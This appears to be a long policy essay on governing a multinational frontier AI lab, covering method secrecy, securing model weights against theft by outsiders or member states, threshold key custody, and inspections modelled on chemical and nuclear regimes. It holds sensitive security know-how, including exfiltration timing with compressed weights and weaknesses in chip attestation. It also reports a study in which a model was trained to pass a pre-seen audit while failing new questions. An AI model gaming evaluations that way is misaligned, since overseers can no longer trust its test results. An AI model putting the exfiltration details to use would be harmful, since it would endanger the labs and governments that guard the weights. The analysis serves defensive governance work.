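|---|---|---|
| 3 times (older estimate) | $160 million | $53 million |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | $80 million | $13 million |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | $30 million | $1.9 million |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | $8 million | $130,000 |

The rates hold only if a latecomer can learn the new methods, so a lab that hid its methods well would slow the fall. But at the higher rates, a secret method is very valuable for only about a year and has little value after three. A country that left the project and then stopped innovating would fall behind almost as quickly.

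Departing engineers keep what they have learned, and a non-compete contract is useless if the competitor is their own government. The treaty could require a member to give a year's notice before leaving, and cut its staff off from new methods on the day it gives notice. Letting the departing country use the methods it already knows, provided it still accepts the lab's inspections and safeguards, would probably achieve more than banning their use. Some countries would break those terms, but they would have used the methods under a ban too.

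### Publishing on purpose

Some joint laboratories give their knowledge away by design. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 CERN also put the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its employees had invented, in the public domain.

The European Future AI Initiative may follow this example if it is as open as Le Fil IA reported. Before the launch, the think tank CFG called for both "appropriate security measures" and effective ways of sharing resources. These aims conflict if the resources include training methods, because a method shared with hundreds of European universities will not stay secret for long.

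Openness has several benefits. A member that can read everything has no reason to spy on the lab or to suspect that its partners are hiding something. Good researchers like to publish, and a lab that forbids it will lose some of them. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and proposed that labs use them to set common limits. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Kaplan used those figures to show that a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. If OpenAI had kept the figures secret, governments might have adopted a limit that stopped the wrong models.

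Pachocki and Kaplan, however, published measurements rather than recipes. A competitor can learn from a loss figure how good a model is but not how to build one, so a lab can usually publish such figures without helping competitors much. It can usually also publish methods of testing models and making them safer, which members should want even their rivals to use. A few of these methods also make models more capable, so the lab would have to check each one before publishing it.

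The case for secrecy is strongest for methods that would let anyone train a dangerous model cheaply, because nobody can take back a publication. Eurochemic's reports probably looked like ordinary chemical engineering in 1970, when few people worried about North Korea. A leaked secret, by contrast, often reaches one country first and may take years to reach others. Iran got its centrifuge blueprints about 12 years after Khan left the Netherlands. That delay gave other governments time to act, although they used little of it. AI methods would spread much faster than machine parts, so the delay after a similar leak might be only months.

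The right policy therefore depends on how far ahead the lab is. A lab with modest computing power and no frontier model would lose little by publishing, and would gain colleagues and trust. The European initiative seems likely to be in this position at first. A lab with the world's best model should keep its training methods secret for as long as they give it a large advantage, perhaps a year or two if the estimates above are right, and then publish those that are not dangerous. A fixed publication date would also reassure members whose staff had only partial access, because they would know when they could check what their partners had done.

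## How could the weights be held so that no outsider and no single member can take them?

A multinational AI lab cannot stop its engineers from remembering its methods, but nobody can memorise model weights, so a thief has to copy the file. For a frontier model, that file takes up terabytes, and the lab can make copying it slow and conspicuous. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on the weights partly for this reason. It also pointed out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the whole file, whereas many engineers need to know the model's design.

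A single, heavily guarded building is the best protection against outsiders. It does little to stop the member state that hosts it, so the lab also has to divide control of the weights among its members.

### How well companies protect their weights now

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels by which attackers each would probably stop.

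| Level | Strongest attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at SL5 as the equivalent of 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of public research, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Some of a multinational lab's own members might be able to mount such an attack.

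Companies were far from Security Level 5 (SL5) at the last public estimate. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart said she thought most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few might have begun some SL4 work. She called this her own estimate, since companies do not publish their levels. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice below SL5. These judgements all come from people who campaign for better security, and companies may have improved since.

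No public evidence confirms that anyone has broken into a frontier company and stolen its weights. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of a customer with early access. The people responsible for both leaks already had copies, so they didn't need to break in.

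In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six companies based in China of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so it doesn't require stealing the weights. The lack of a confirmed theft of weights is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might not announce it.

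### A building designed for SL5

The SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted in March 2026 concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues expect reaching SL5 to take more than five years.

The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", groups of machines that can read the weights, and each enclave must fit within one facility. Engineers cannot type in new code and run it there, because the machines accept only programs that other staff have tested and digitally signed. Most research happens on the rest of the closed network, where the rules are looser.

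The rooms have no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Computers give off faint radio signals, and a sensitive receiver can sometimes recover data from them. So the draft calls for metal-shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power.

Data sent by cable between two buildings on the network has to pass through at least two encryption machines from different manufacturers, one after the other. This would help against a compromised supplier such as Crypto AG, unless one intelligence service controlled both manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even two machines could protect a long-distance link from the most capable states.

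A closed network is awkward for an organisation whose members joined to use the model, because a ministry in Seoul, for example, could not send the model questions over the internet. The draft allows remote offices on the network if they meet the same security rules, so the lab could build a guarded room in each member's capital. Officials who wanted an assistant at their ordinary desks would have to use a less sensitive model.

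### How long would a theft take?

The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is built into the hardware, so a hacker who controlled every computer inside still could not exceed it, and it works even if nobody notices the theft.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed in a data centre. At 1 megabit a second, slower than most home broadband, it would take about 185 days. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a specific limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model.

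A thief can steal the weights faster by compressing them first. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work well immediately. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can compress the weights much more crudely and repair the damage later with extra training. They estimate that this could shrink the file by a factor of 16 to 100. The factor of 16 comes from a test on a model hundreds of times smaller than a frontier one, and the factor of 100 is less certain.

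The table applies these factors to the 2-terabyte file. As in Brown and colleagues' work, the last column assumes a fixed chance of discovery each day, here 1%.

| Size of the file | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (uncompressed) | 27 minutes | 185 days | 16% |
| 125 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 100 seconds | 12 days | 89% |
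| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 16 seconds | 2 days | 98% |

To make the smallest file take 185 days again, the lab would have to lower the limit to 10 kilobits a second. That still allows about 200 words of plain text a second, or 18 million a day, enough for 3,600 people to read ten pages of answers each. Pictures, audio or long programs would use up this capacity much sooner. The lab could save capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

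Brown and colleagues assume that part of the file is worth far less than the whole. This is usually right for a thief who wants to run the model immediately, because each answer depends on calculations in every layer. But someone with nine tenths of the weights could train replacements for the rest, probably for much less than it would cost to train a new model. The lab should therefore treat an unexplained gigabyte leaving the enclave as an emergency, even if most of the file is still inside.

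Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding a mark in the weights to identify stolen copies, which they found cheap and effective. A multinational lab could mark each site's copy differently, so that a leaked file would show which site had lost it. The mark would not help if a government kept the stolen model secret and used it only on its own computers.

A limit on outgoing data doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, which can be as short as a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart said in her talk. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the lab would still need searches at the door and staff working in pairs.

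### Splitting the key among nine founders

Forethought proposes threshold custody, which splits a decryption key so that a set number of holders must agree before anyone can use it. The lab would encrypt the weights, and two thirds of the nine founding members would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought qualifies this with "if technically feasible" and suggests giving each founder part of the encrypted weights. Splitting the key is simpler than splitting the weights, because a typical key is only 256 bits long.

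In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7 and there are three holders, any two of whom should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives each holder a different point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find its height at *x* = 0, which is the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can have any height at *x* = 0.

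For six of nine holders, the lab replaces the line with a curve:

*y* = key + a<sub>1</sub>*x* + a<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>3</sub>*x*<sup>3</sup> + a<sub>4</sub>*x*<sup>4</sup> + a<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>

The five numbers a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>5</sub> are random, and each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points determine the whole curve, including the key, but five are compatible with every possible key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five holders together learn nothing about the key.

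The lab could use the method as follows:

1. Engineers from all nine founders inspect a device in a sealed room. It creates a random key, encrypts the weights, calculates nine shares of the key and erases the key itself.
2. Each founder takes one share home. The encrypted weights can stay in several countries, because nobody can read them without six shares.
3. When the lab wants to run the model, it tells the founders which machines and which program it will use, and for how long.
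4. Six founders send their shares to a device at the site. The device rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights for the chips and erases the key again.

If each of nine founders held one share of the key and decrypting the weights took six, any four founders could block a run, and the lab could lose three shares without losing the model. In Forethought's plan, the five Five Eyes countries would need one more founder to decrypt the weights, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could stop them by acting together.

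The United States could not decrypt the weights alone, even with 52% of the equity, while six of the other founders could do so together. The US government would probably object. The lab could meet this objection by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only the United States held, but then the United States could stop the other members from decrypting them.

The split also makes theft harder for outsiders. If a spy service had a 10% chance of stealing each founder's share, and the chances were independent, it would get six or more of the nine shares only about once in 16,000 attempts. The chances would not be independent if all the founders kept their shares in the same kind of device, because one flaw could expose every share.

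Threshold custody works best for a finished model in storage. During training the weights change constantly, and the machines save copies and restart after faults, so six governments could not approve every step. They would have to approve a whole training run in advance, and the site would then hold readable weights for weeks or months.

### Switches that every founder controls

Forethought proposes giving every founder access to kill switches for the data centres, but does not say how many founders would have to agree to use them. A founder that could stop the machines alone could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, but requiring several founders to agree would give the host more time to act before the machines were stopped.

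A button in Tokyo also depends on a cable that ends on American soil, which the host could cut. Chips that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed would be safer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a small processor that enforces rules on how the chip is used. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a procedure in which a set number of parties must approve any change. A similar procedure could require six of the nine founders to renew the chips' permission every day.

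These chips are still a proposal with several technical problems to solve, and early versions might be less secure. Even perfect chips would have a serious limitation, because they could stop the machines they are installed in but couldn't stop a copy of the weights from running on other hardware. A host planning a takeover would try to copy the weights first and then run them on ordinary chips, which the United States has plenty of.

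### The weights must be readable while the model runs

In practice, a model's weights must be decrypted before it can run. Anthropic explains in a paper on running models confidentially that the computation needs full access to the weights, the user's input and the model's output. Even if all nine founders kept their shares secure, whoever controlled the machines might therefore copy the weights minutes after six founders had agreed to decrypt them. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but they are much too slow for a frontier model.

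Confidential computing is the main answer available today. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. It also produces a signed statement of which program it is running, which is called attestation. The founders could withhold their shares until the chips had produced the right statement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related arrangement in which the lab encrypts the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. The paper says this is unlikely to survive physical attacks unless manufacturers strengthen the chips substantially.

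A host state could take a chip to a laboratory and spend months attacking it physically. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers of commercial AI chips do not design against such attacks, and that some of the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the same computer. NVIDIA says that its protected mode for groups of eight older chips, the H100 and H200, does not encrypt the links between the chips, in order to improve performance. Someone with access to those links might be able to read the data on them.

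Newer equipment should be better. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA now designs confidential computing into every component of its latest racks. But in a survey VentureBeat cites, 84% of respondents had trouble checking attestations.

Attestation raises another problem for rival members. The founders would accept a chip's attestation because the manufacturer had certified the chip with its secret key. If the American government obtained that key, it could write software that imitated a genuine chip, and the founders would send their shares to that software. No public evidence suggests that this has happened, but the founders would be relying on an American company to keep its key from the American government.

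Confidential computing helps protect the weights from hackers and dishonest administrators. It would also force a host to attempt a much harder attack than plugging in a drive, but it is not yet strong enough to stop a determined host that has physical control of the machines.

### A sealed module for finished models

Gekker and colleagues describe a stronger device, the secure weight module. It would keep the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, with no operating system and only a few permitted commands. The weights would go into a store that accepts them once and has no path to the outside. The module would receive questions and return answers. If someone tried to open the case, it would erase its secrets.

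A module like this would suit a multinational lab well, because the lab could put one on a member's territory without trusting that member with the weights. Gekker and colleagues mention international agreements as a possible use. They hope the protection would slow the model by less than 10%. The complete device is probably several years from production, and security firms have estimated that making hardware resist tampering by states will take 18 months to four years.

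The module would not protect a model during training, because it is designed only to run finished ones. Members could still collect the model's answers for distillation. Engineers from rival members would have to check the module for hidden weaknesses, as with any encryption machine. The founders would also have to agree on who creates and replaces the keys, which the vendor usually does on today's protected chips.

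Until such a module exists, the lab could split the model's weights between data centres in two countries, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes. The first data centre would run a question through its layers and send the intermediate results to the second, so neither host could run the model alone.

Splitting the model between two countries would require them to exchange a great deal of data. If the link carried 10,000 numbers of 16 bits for each token (a word or part of a word), a limit of 1 megabit a second would allow only about six tokens a second for all users together. A faster link would make it easier for an outsider to get the weights out. Each host could also try to use the intermediate results to train a replacement for the half it lacked, so splitting the model would make theft by a host more expensive but would not prevent it.

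### One site or several

Keeping the weights at several sites gives an outsider more chances to steal them. If a capable spy service had a 5% chance each year of stealing the readable weights from any one site, it would have about a 19% chance of stealing them from at least one of four similar sites. Thiergart and colleagues allow several enclaves, but they forbid direct network connections between enclaves and require staff to carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives. They admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Forethought's plan to divide the data centres between the United States and other founders would therefore be hard to combine with SL5, unless each site trained a different model.

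A single site, however, puts everything on one country's territory. The host may have promised in the headquarters agreement not to enter, but its army could get in within hours.

Members may also ask for their own copies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares keeping a jointly trained model in one place with sending the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. Local copies would respond faster, but the paper considers them only if the information system is secure enough. The leaks from Meta and Mistral suggest how easily an authorised copy can be leaked.

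| Arrangement | Outsiders | Members |
|---|---|---|
| One site with readable weights | One target | The host could take the weights |
| A full copy in each member country | Many targets | Any member could take the weights |
| A model split between two hosts | A thief needs both halves | Each host would have to rebuild the missing half |
| One running site, with encrypted copies elsewhere | One target | The host could take the weights, but the others could restart the model |

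The last arrangement seems the best available now. The lab would run the model at one SL5 site, store encrypted copies in two or three other countries and give every founder a share of the key. If the host seized the site, it might get the weights, but six founders could still decrypt a copy and continue elsewhere, provided they had enough chips there.

The founders could reduce the temptation further by choosing a host with few AI chips of its own. Such a country would gain less from stealing a model, although it could still sell the weights or give them to an ally. It might also find it harder to resist pressure from a powerful neighbour.

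### American rules for an international building

The SL5 draft takes most of its rules from the United States government. Its controls build on a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The design of the rooms comes from American intelligence rules, and the shielding of the racks comes from an NSA specification. The draft says that NSA-certified encryption machines may be preferable to ordinary commercial ones, if the government cooperates. It leaves open how to judge background checks on people who are not American.

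Nevo goes further and proposes that the American government own the SL5 data centres, and that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack them every quarter to test the defences. This makes sense for Nevo and the SL5 drafters' aim of protecting American companies. But if China were a member of the lab, it could hardly accept the CIA as a tester, and Germany or South Korea might be uneasy too.

Distrust of American standards has some basis. In 2013 the New York Times reported, citing documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had put a hidden weakness in a NIST-approved method for generating random numbers. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it. That doesn't make the rest of NIST's work suspect, and thousands of foreign experts study its encryption standards. Rival members could adopt the published parts of the SL5 draft and choose the equipment themselves.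 The draft requires encryption machines to pass an American test, but that test is based on an international standard, so laboratories in other countries could check machines against the same rules.

### Who could certify the site?

Under the SL5 draft, an organisation's own security chief certifies its building. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives any real assurance. Self-certification would certainly not be enough for a multinational lab, because the security chief would be a citizen of one of the rival states.

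No existing body could certify the site to all the members. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not inspect buildings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites nuclear inspections and ISO's encryption standards as precedents for joint work on protecting weights. It suggests rivals could develop ways for outsiders to check security without seeing the weights or a company's other secrets.

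Governments already accept some of each other's security tests. About 30, not including China or Russia, recognise certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement. But for most products, they have agreed to recognise only the lowest two of seven levels of testing. They would probably insist on doing their own tests for the world's most valuable model.

The lab could therefore form a joint team from the members' security agencies, including at least two that distrust each other. The team should start before the foundations are laid. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, and it eventually had to rebuild the top floors. The team would watch the construction, take apart randomly chosen chips and encryption machines, and try to break in before any weights arrived. Some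 of the team would then stay permanently. Gekker and colleagues point to the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every working reactor site.

Letting governments' inspectors test the enclave would be risky, because an inspector who finds a weakness can tell her own government about it and hide it from the others. Having two rival agencies repeat each test independently would make a weakness harder to hide. The lab should also change locks, passwords and keys after the inspection, and bar the visiting testers from returning to the enclave once the weights are there.

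The members might still disagree about whether the building was safe, so it would be better to send each agency's verdict to all of them than to issue a single certificate by vote. A majority vote would not reassure a country that had lost it, and a unanimity rule would let any member close the lab. A founder that did not trust the site could withhold its share of the key, and if four did so, the weights would stay encrypted until the lab had fixed the problem.

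## How can inspectors check without carrying secrets away?

Inspections would move secrets in two directions. Members of a multinational AI lab would send inspectors to check that the host had not altered the shared model or started an unapproved training run. Those inspectors would go home to governments that might want to copy the lab's methods. An AI inspectorate would send staff into national and company labs, and they would bring their notes back to its headquarters. Iran's acquisition of confidential IAEA papers shows how much an inspected government may want such files.

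Chemical and nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Treaties limit what inspectors may see and write down, and engineers have built machines that limit what inspectors can learn.

### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

Managed access rules let a site hide secrets unrelated to an inspection while still allowing inspectors to answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has detailed managed access rules for challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of cheating and names a site for the OPCW to inspect. The inspection team may not include citizens of either country.

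The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. It may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings to enter, rather than all of them. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

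Chemical inspections can protect trade secrets because they ask a narrow question. A chemist can find out whether a factory contains nerve agent without learning how it makes its pesticides. An AI inspector checking whether a lab is training a forbidden model may need to see the training code, which also contains the lab's algorithmic secrets. If the lab covers its screens to protect those secrets, it also hides the evidence the inspector needs.

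The timetable would also be too slow for AI. Up to 108 hours (four and a half days) may pass between the team's arrival and its entry to the site. Inspectors can watch the exits and check lorries, but the rules exempt people leaving the site and their private cars from inspection. That exemption makes sense for tanks of chemicals, but an employee could walk out with model weights on a portable drive, and the lab could delete its logs without anything leaving the building.

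Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW has long experience of routine inspections at declared sites, but nobody knows how well these rules would work against a government that was hiding something.

The nationality rule would not work at an international lab because all the members own it, so every member's citizens would belong to the inspected side. The lab could instead require inspectors from at least two rival members to go everywhere together and see the same things, so that no government gets a private look, although each would learn something.

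### Files, reports and refused inspectors

Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for the information they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to notice. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Photographs and plans needed for inspecting a particular site can stay locked up there. As far as its work allows, the organisation should store its files in a form that does not directly identify the site.

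Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave. That is probably longer than most AI training methods stay valuable, so the same period would suit an AI inspectorate. Enforcing the agreement would be harder than setting its length, because a former inspector may have gone home to a government that wants the secrets.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has similar rules. The agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", a promise that also appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper with a draft AI treaty. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can examine the drawings in that state and leave them there. An AI inspectorate should copy this rule, because thieves cannot steal documents from its headquarters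 if inspectors never bring them there.

Both systems let states object to individual inspectors. The OPCW tells a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Under the IAEA's agreement, a state can reject an inspector when the agency proposes her or at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board.

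A government can use its right to refuse inspectors to keep out suspected spies, or to keep out the people most likely to catch it breaking the rules. Iran's rejection of inspectors from three European states could have served either purpose. The danger is greater in AI because few people understand how to train a frontier model, and by rejecting them a lab could leave the inspectorate with nobody who could follow the code. The treaty could let each member refuse any inspector, provided it always accepted a minimum number with each essential skill.

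### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) went to Iraq to eliminate its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. Former inspector Scott Ritter explained in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) that the units that hid Iraq's weapons also protected its president, Saddam Hussein. Anyone listening in on those units for news of the weapons would therefore also hear about the president's security.

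UNSCOM did listen to the units' communications. Officials told TIME that Ritter persuaded the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, to provide scanners for the units' radio and mobile phone frequencies, and that inspectors carried these around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his colleagues worried that this was becoming too dangerous.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept their coded radio messages, and said UNSCOM had asked it to. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy the intercepted material relevant to disarmament and kept other material. The newspapers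 said the material it kept had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

The denials were narrower than they sounded. Butler said that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". The State Department's spokesman denied working with UNSCOM "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime", which left open whether the information had been useful to the United States for that purpose. *Now Butler Admits UN May Have Fed Iraqi Secrets to US* (Riley, 1999) reports that Butler conceded within days that intelligence from his team might have reached the United States without his involvement.

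A more serious accusation followed in March, when the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The technicians had installed the equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras in Iraqi installations to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. The White House and the State Department refused to comment. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, denied knowledge of it. Officials have admitted the radio interception, but the story of the hidden antennas depends on unnamed American officials.

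Inspections in Iraq had already stopped before the spying reports, but the reports made them much harder to restart. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff had left before the December air strikes. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the inspection system's chances of survival were fading. The Security Council was already divided, and Iraq, which had long called the inspectors American spies, now had evidence for it. A UN panel recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff worked for the UN.

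An AI inspectorate could rely on tips from national intelligence services without letting those services keep a private copy of anything its inspectors collected. It could also buy its own equipment. For each inspection, it could bring several identical devices and let the inspected lab choose one at random to take apart, which would give the lab a good chance of finding a hidden antenna.

### A machine that answers yes or no

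From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a harder version of this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted to show that they were permanently removing plutonium from their weapons programmes. Some of it still had the shape and composition of weapon parts, and the IAEA had to reach its own conclusions without learning how to design a bomb.

Detectors that measure the radiation from plutonium would have revealed too much. The solution was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a design with three questions:

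- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is there less than one tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

The detectors and computers would sit inside shielded cabinets, with simple switches as the only controls. The computers would have no hard drives and would keep secret measurements only in memory that goes blank without power. The inspector would see yes or no for each question. If anyone tried to open the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the memory.

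The host feared that the device would secretly store or transmit the full measurement, while the inspector feared that the host had rigged it to pass any item and could not check by looking at the data. The design therefore had an open mode, in which both sides could see the full results for unclassified plutonium, and a secure mode for weapon parts. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating the mode, so rigging it to give false results only for the secret items would have been difficult.

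In the summer of 2000, American scientists demonstrated a prototype on a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. They then let the Russians choose an unclassified sample to be measured again in secure mode. Two prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, which made them difficult to repair because nobody could see the data that would have explained them.

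A positive result from the machine did not prove that an object came from a warhead. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties decided not to try to establish this. By November 2001 Russia and the United States had almost agreed on a model treaty, but the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest. The project ended in 2002 without any real inspections.

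Trust in the electronics is still an obstacle, because nobody can check the millions of microscopic components in a digital chip for a hidden function. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, therefore built a device with no digital chips. It has about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and the sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. They acknowledge that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or delivery.

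An AI inspectorate cannot copy this approach directly. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, and no collection of 500 parts could run a language model. The two sides would have to trust at least some chips they cannot fully examine.

### Matching a model to its fingerprint

An inspector can use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, to check whether a lab is still running the model that testers approved, without seeing the weights. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, often written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to make a different file with the same hash.

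The check could work as follows:

1. The lab calculates the fingerprint of its 2-terabyte weights file and registers it with the inspectorate before any testing starts.
2. Testers examine the model with that fingerprint, and the inspectorate approves it.
3. Months later, the inspector visits and picks some of the lab's machines at random. She sends each one a new random number, so that the lab cannot answer with an old recording.
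4. Each machine loads the weights into the protected area of its chips and calculates their fingerprint. It signs the fingerprint and her random number with a secret key built into the hardware.
5. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the registered one.

The inspector leaves with a few lines of text and no weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed check of this kind. The check calculates the fingerprint once, when the model starts, because repeating the calculation for every answer would waste time. It therefore relies on the chip to stop anyone from changing the weights afterwards.

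A thief could use a model's fingerprint to confirm that a stolen copy was genuine. The lab can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the fingerprint calculation and giving that number only to the protected chips.

### What a match leaves unproved

If the hardware reports correctly, a match proves that the chosen machines loaded exactly the registered file, but not that the file is safe. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) makes the same point about secret programs, where an inspector learns only that "something with this digest is running".

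The tests before registration may not settle this either. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pass an audit whose questions its developer had seen in advance. It scored over 99% on those questions and less than 30% on new ones of the same kind. A fingerprint registered after the test would have certified this model. The lab therefore has to register the fingerprint before the testers choose their questions, and the testers need new questions each time.

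The weights are also only part of the system a user interacts with. A lab could run the approved weights with different instructions or without the filter that blocks dangerous requests, so the inspectorate would need fingerprints of the instructions and filter too. Legitimate changes would also cause mismatches. Compressing the model to cut running costs changes the file, and a lab that updated its model weekly would have to register each new version.

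A match on 50 machines gives inspectors no information about a 51st machine in another building, or about whether a thief has already copied the file. The signature could also be forged, because the inspected government would have the chips and could attack them physically.

### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

Keeping test questions new is expensive, so testers want to hide them from the lab, while the lab wants to hide its weights from the testers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that hides both. Google sent its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into the protected area of an H100 chip, and testers from AVERI, an American auditing organisation, sent in encrypted questions that no model had seen, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

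In the full version of an information barrier for AI, each side reads and approves the other's program before anything runs. If part of a program is secret, software checks that this part uses only operations from a list of harmless ones, none of which can send data outside. These checks matter because a protected area does not by itself stop a program from using the network, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes.

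The 2026 test fell short of the full version. Rewriting Gemini to use only operations that outsiders could inspect would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not see. Google also owned the cloud computer and ran the service that checked the chip's signed statement, so AVERI had to trust the model's developer to host the test and do part of the verification. That may be reasonable for a company's voluntary test, but a Chinese inspector would probably not accept it from an American lab, or an American inspector from a Chinese lab.

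Imamura proposes that an automatic auditor examine the hidden source code inside a protected area and sign its findings. A second program would prove that the lab had built its software from that same code. He demonstrated the audit on a small scale, using a standard tool that looks for security flaws in Python programs. A dishonest lab could run many different audits and show only the favourable results, so the inspectorate would have to choose the audit.

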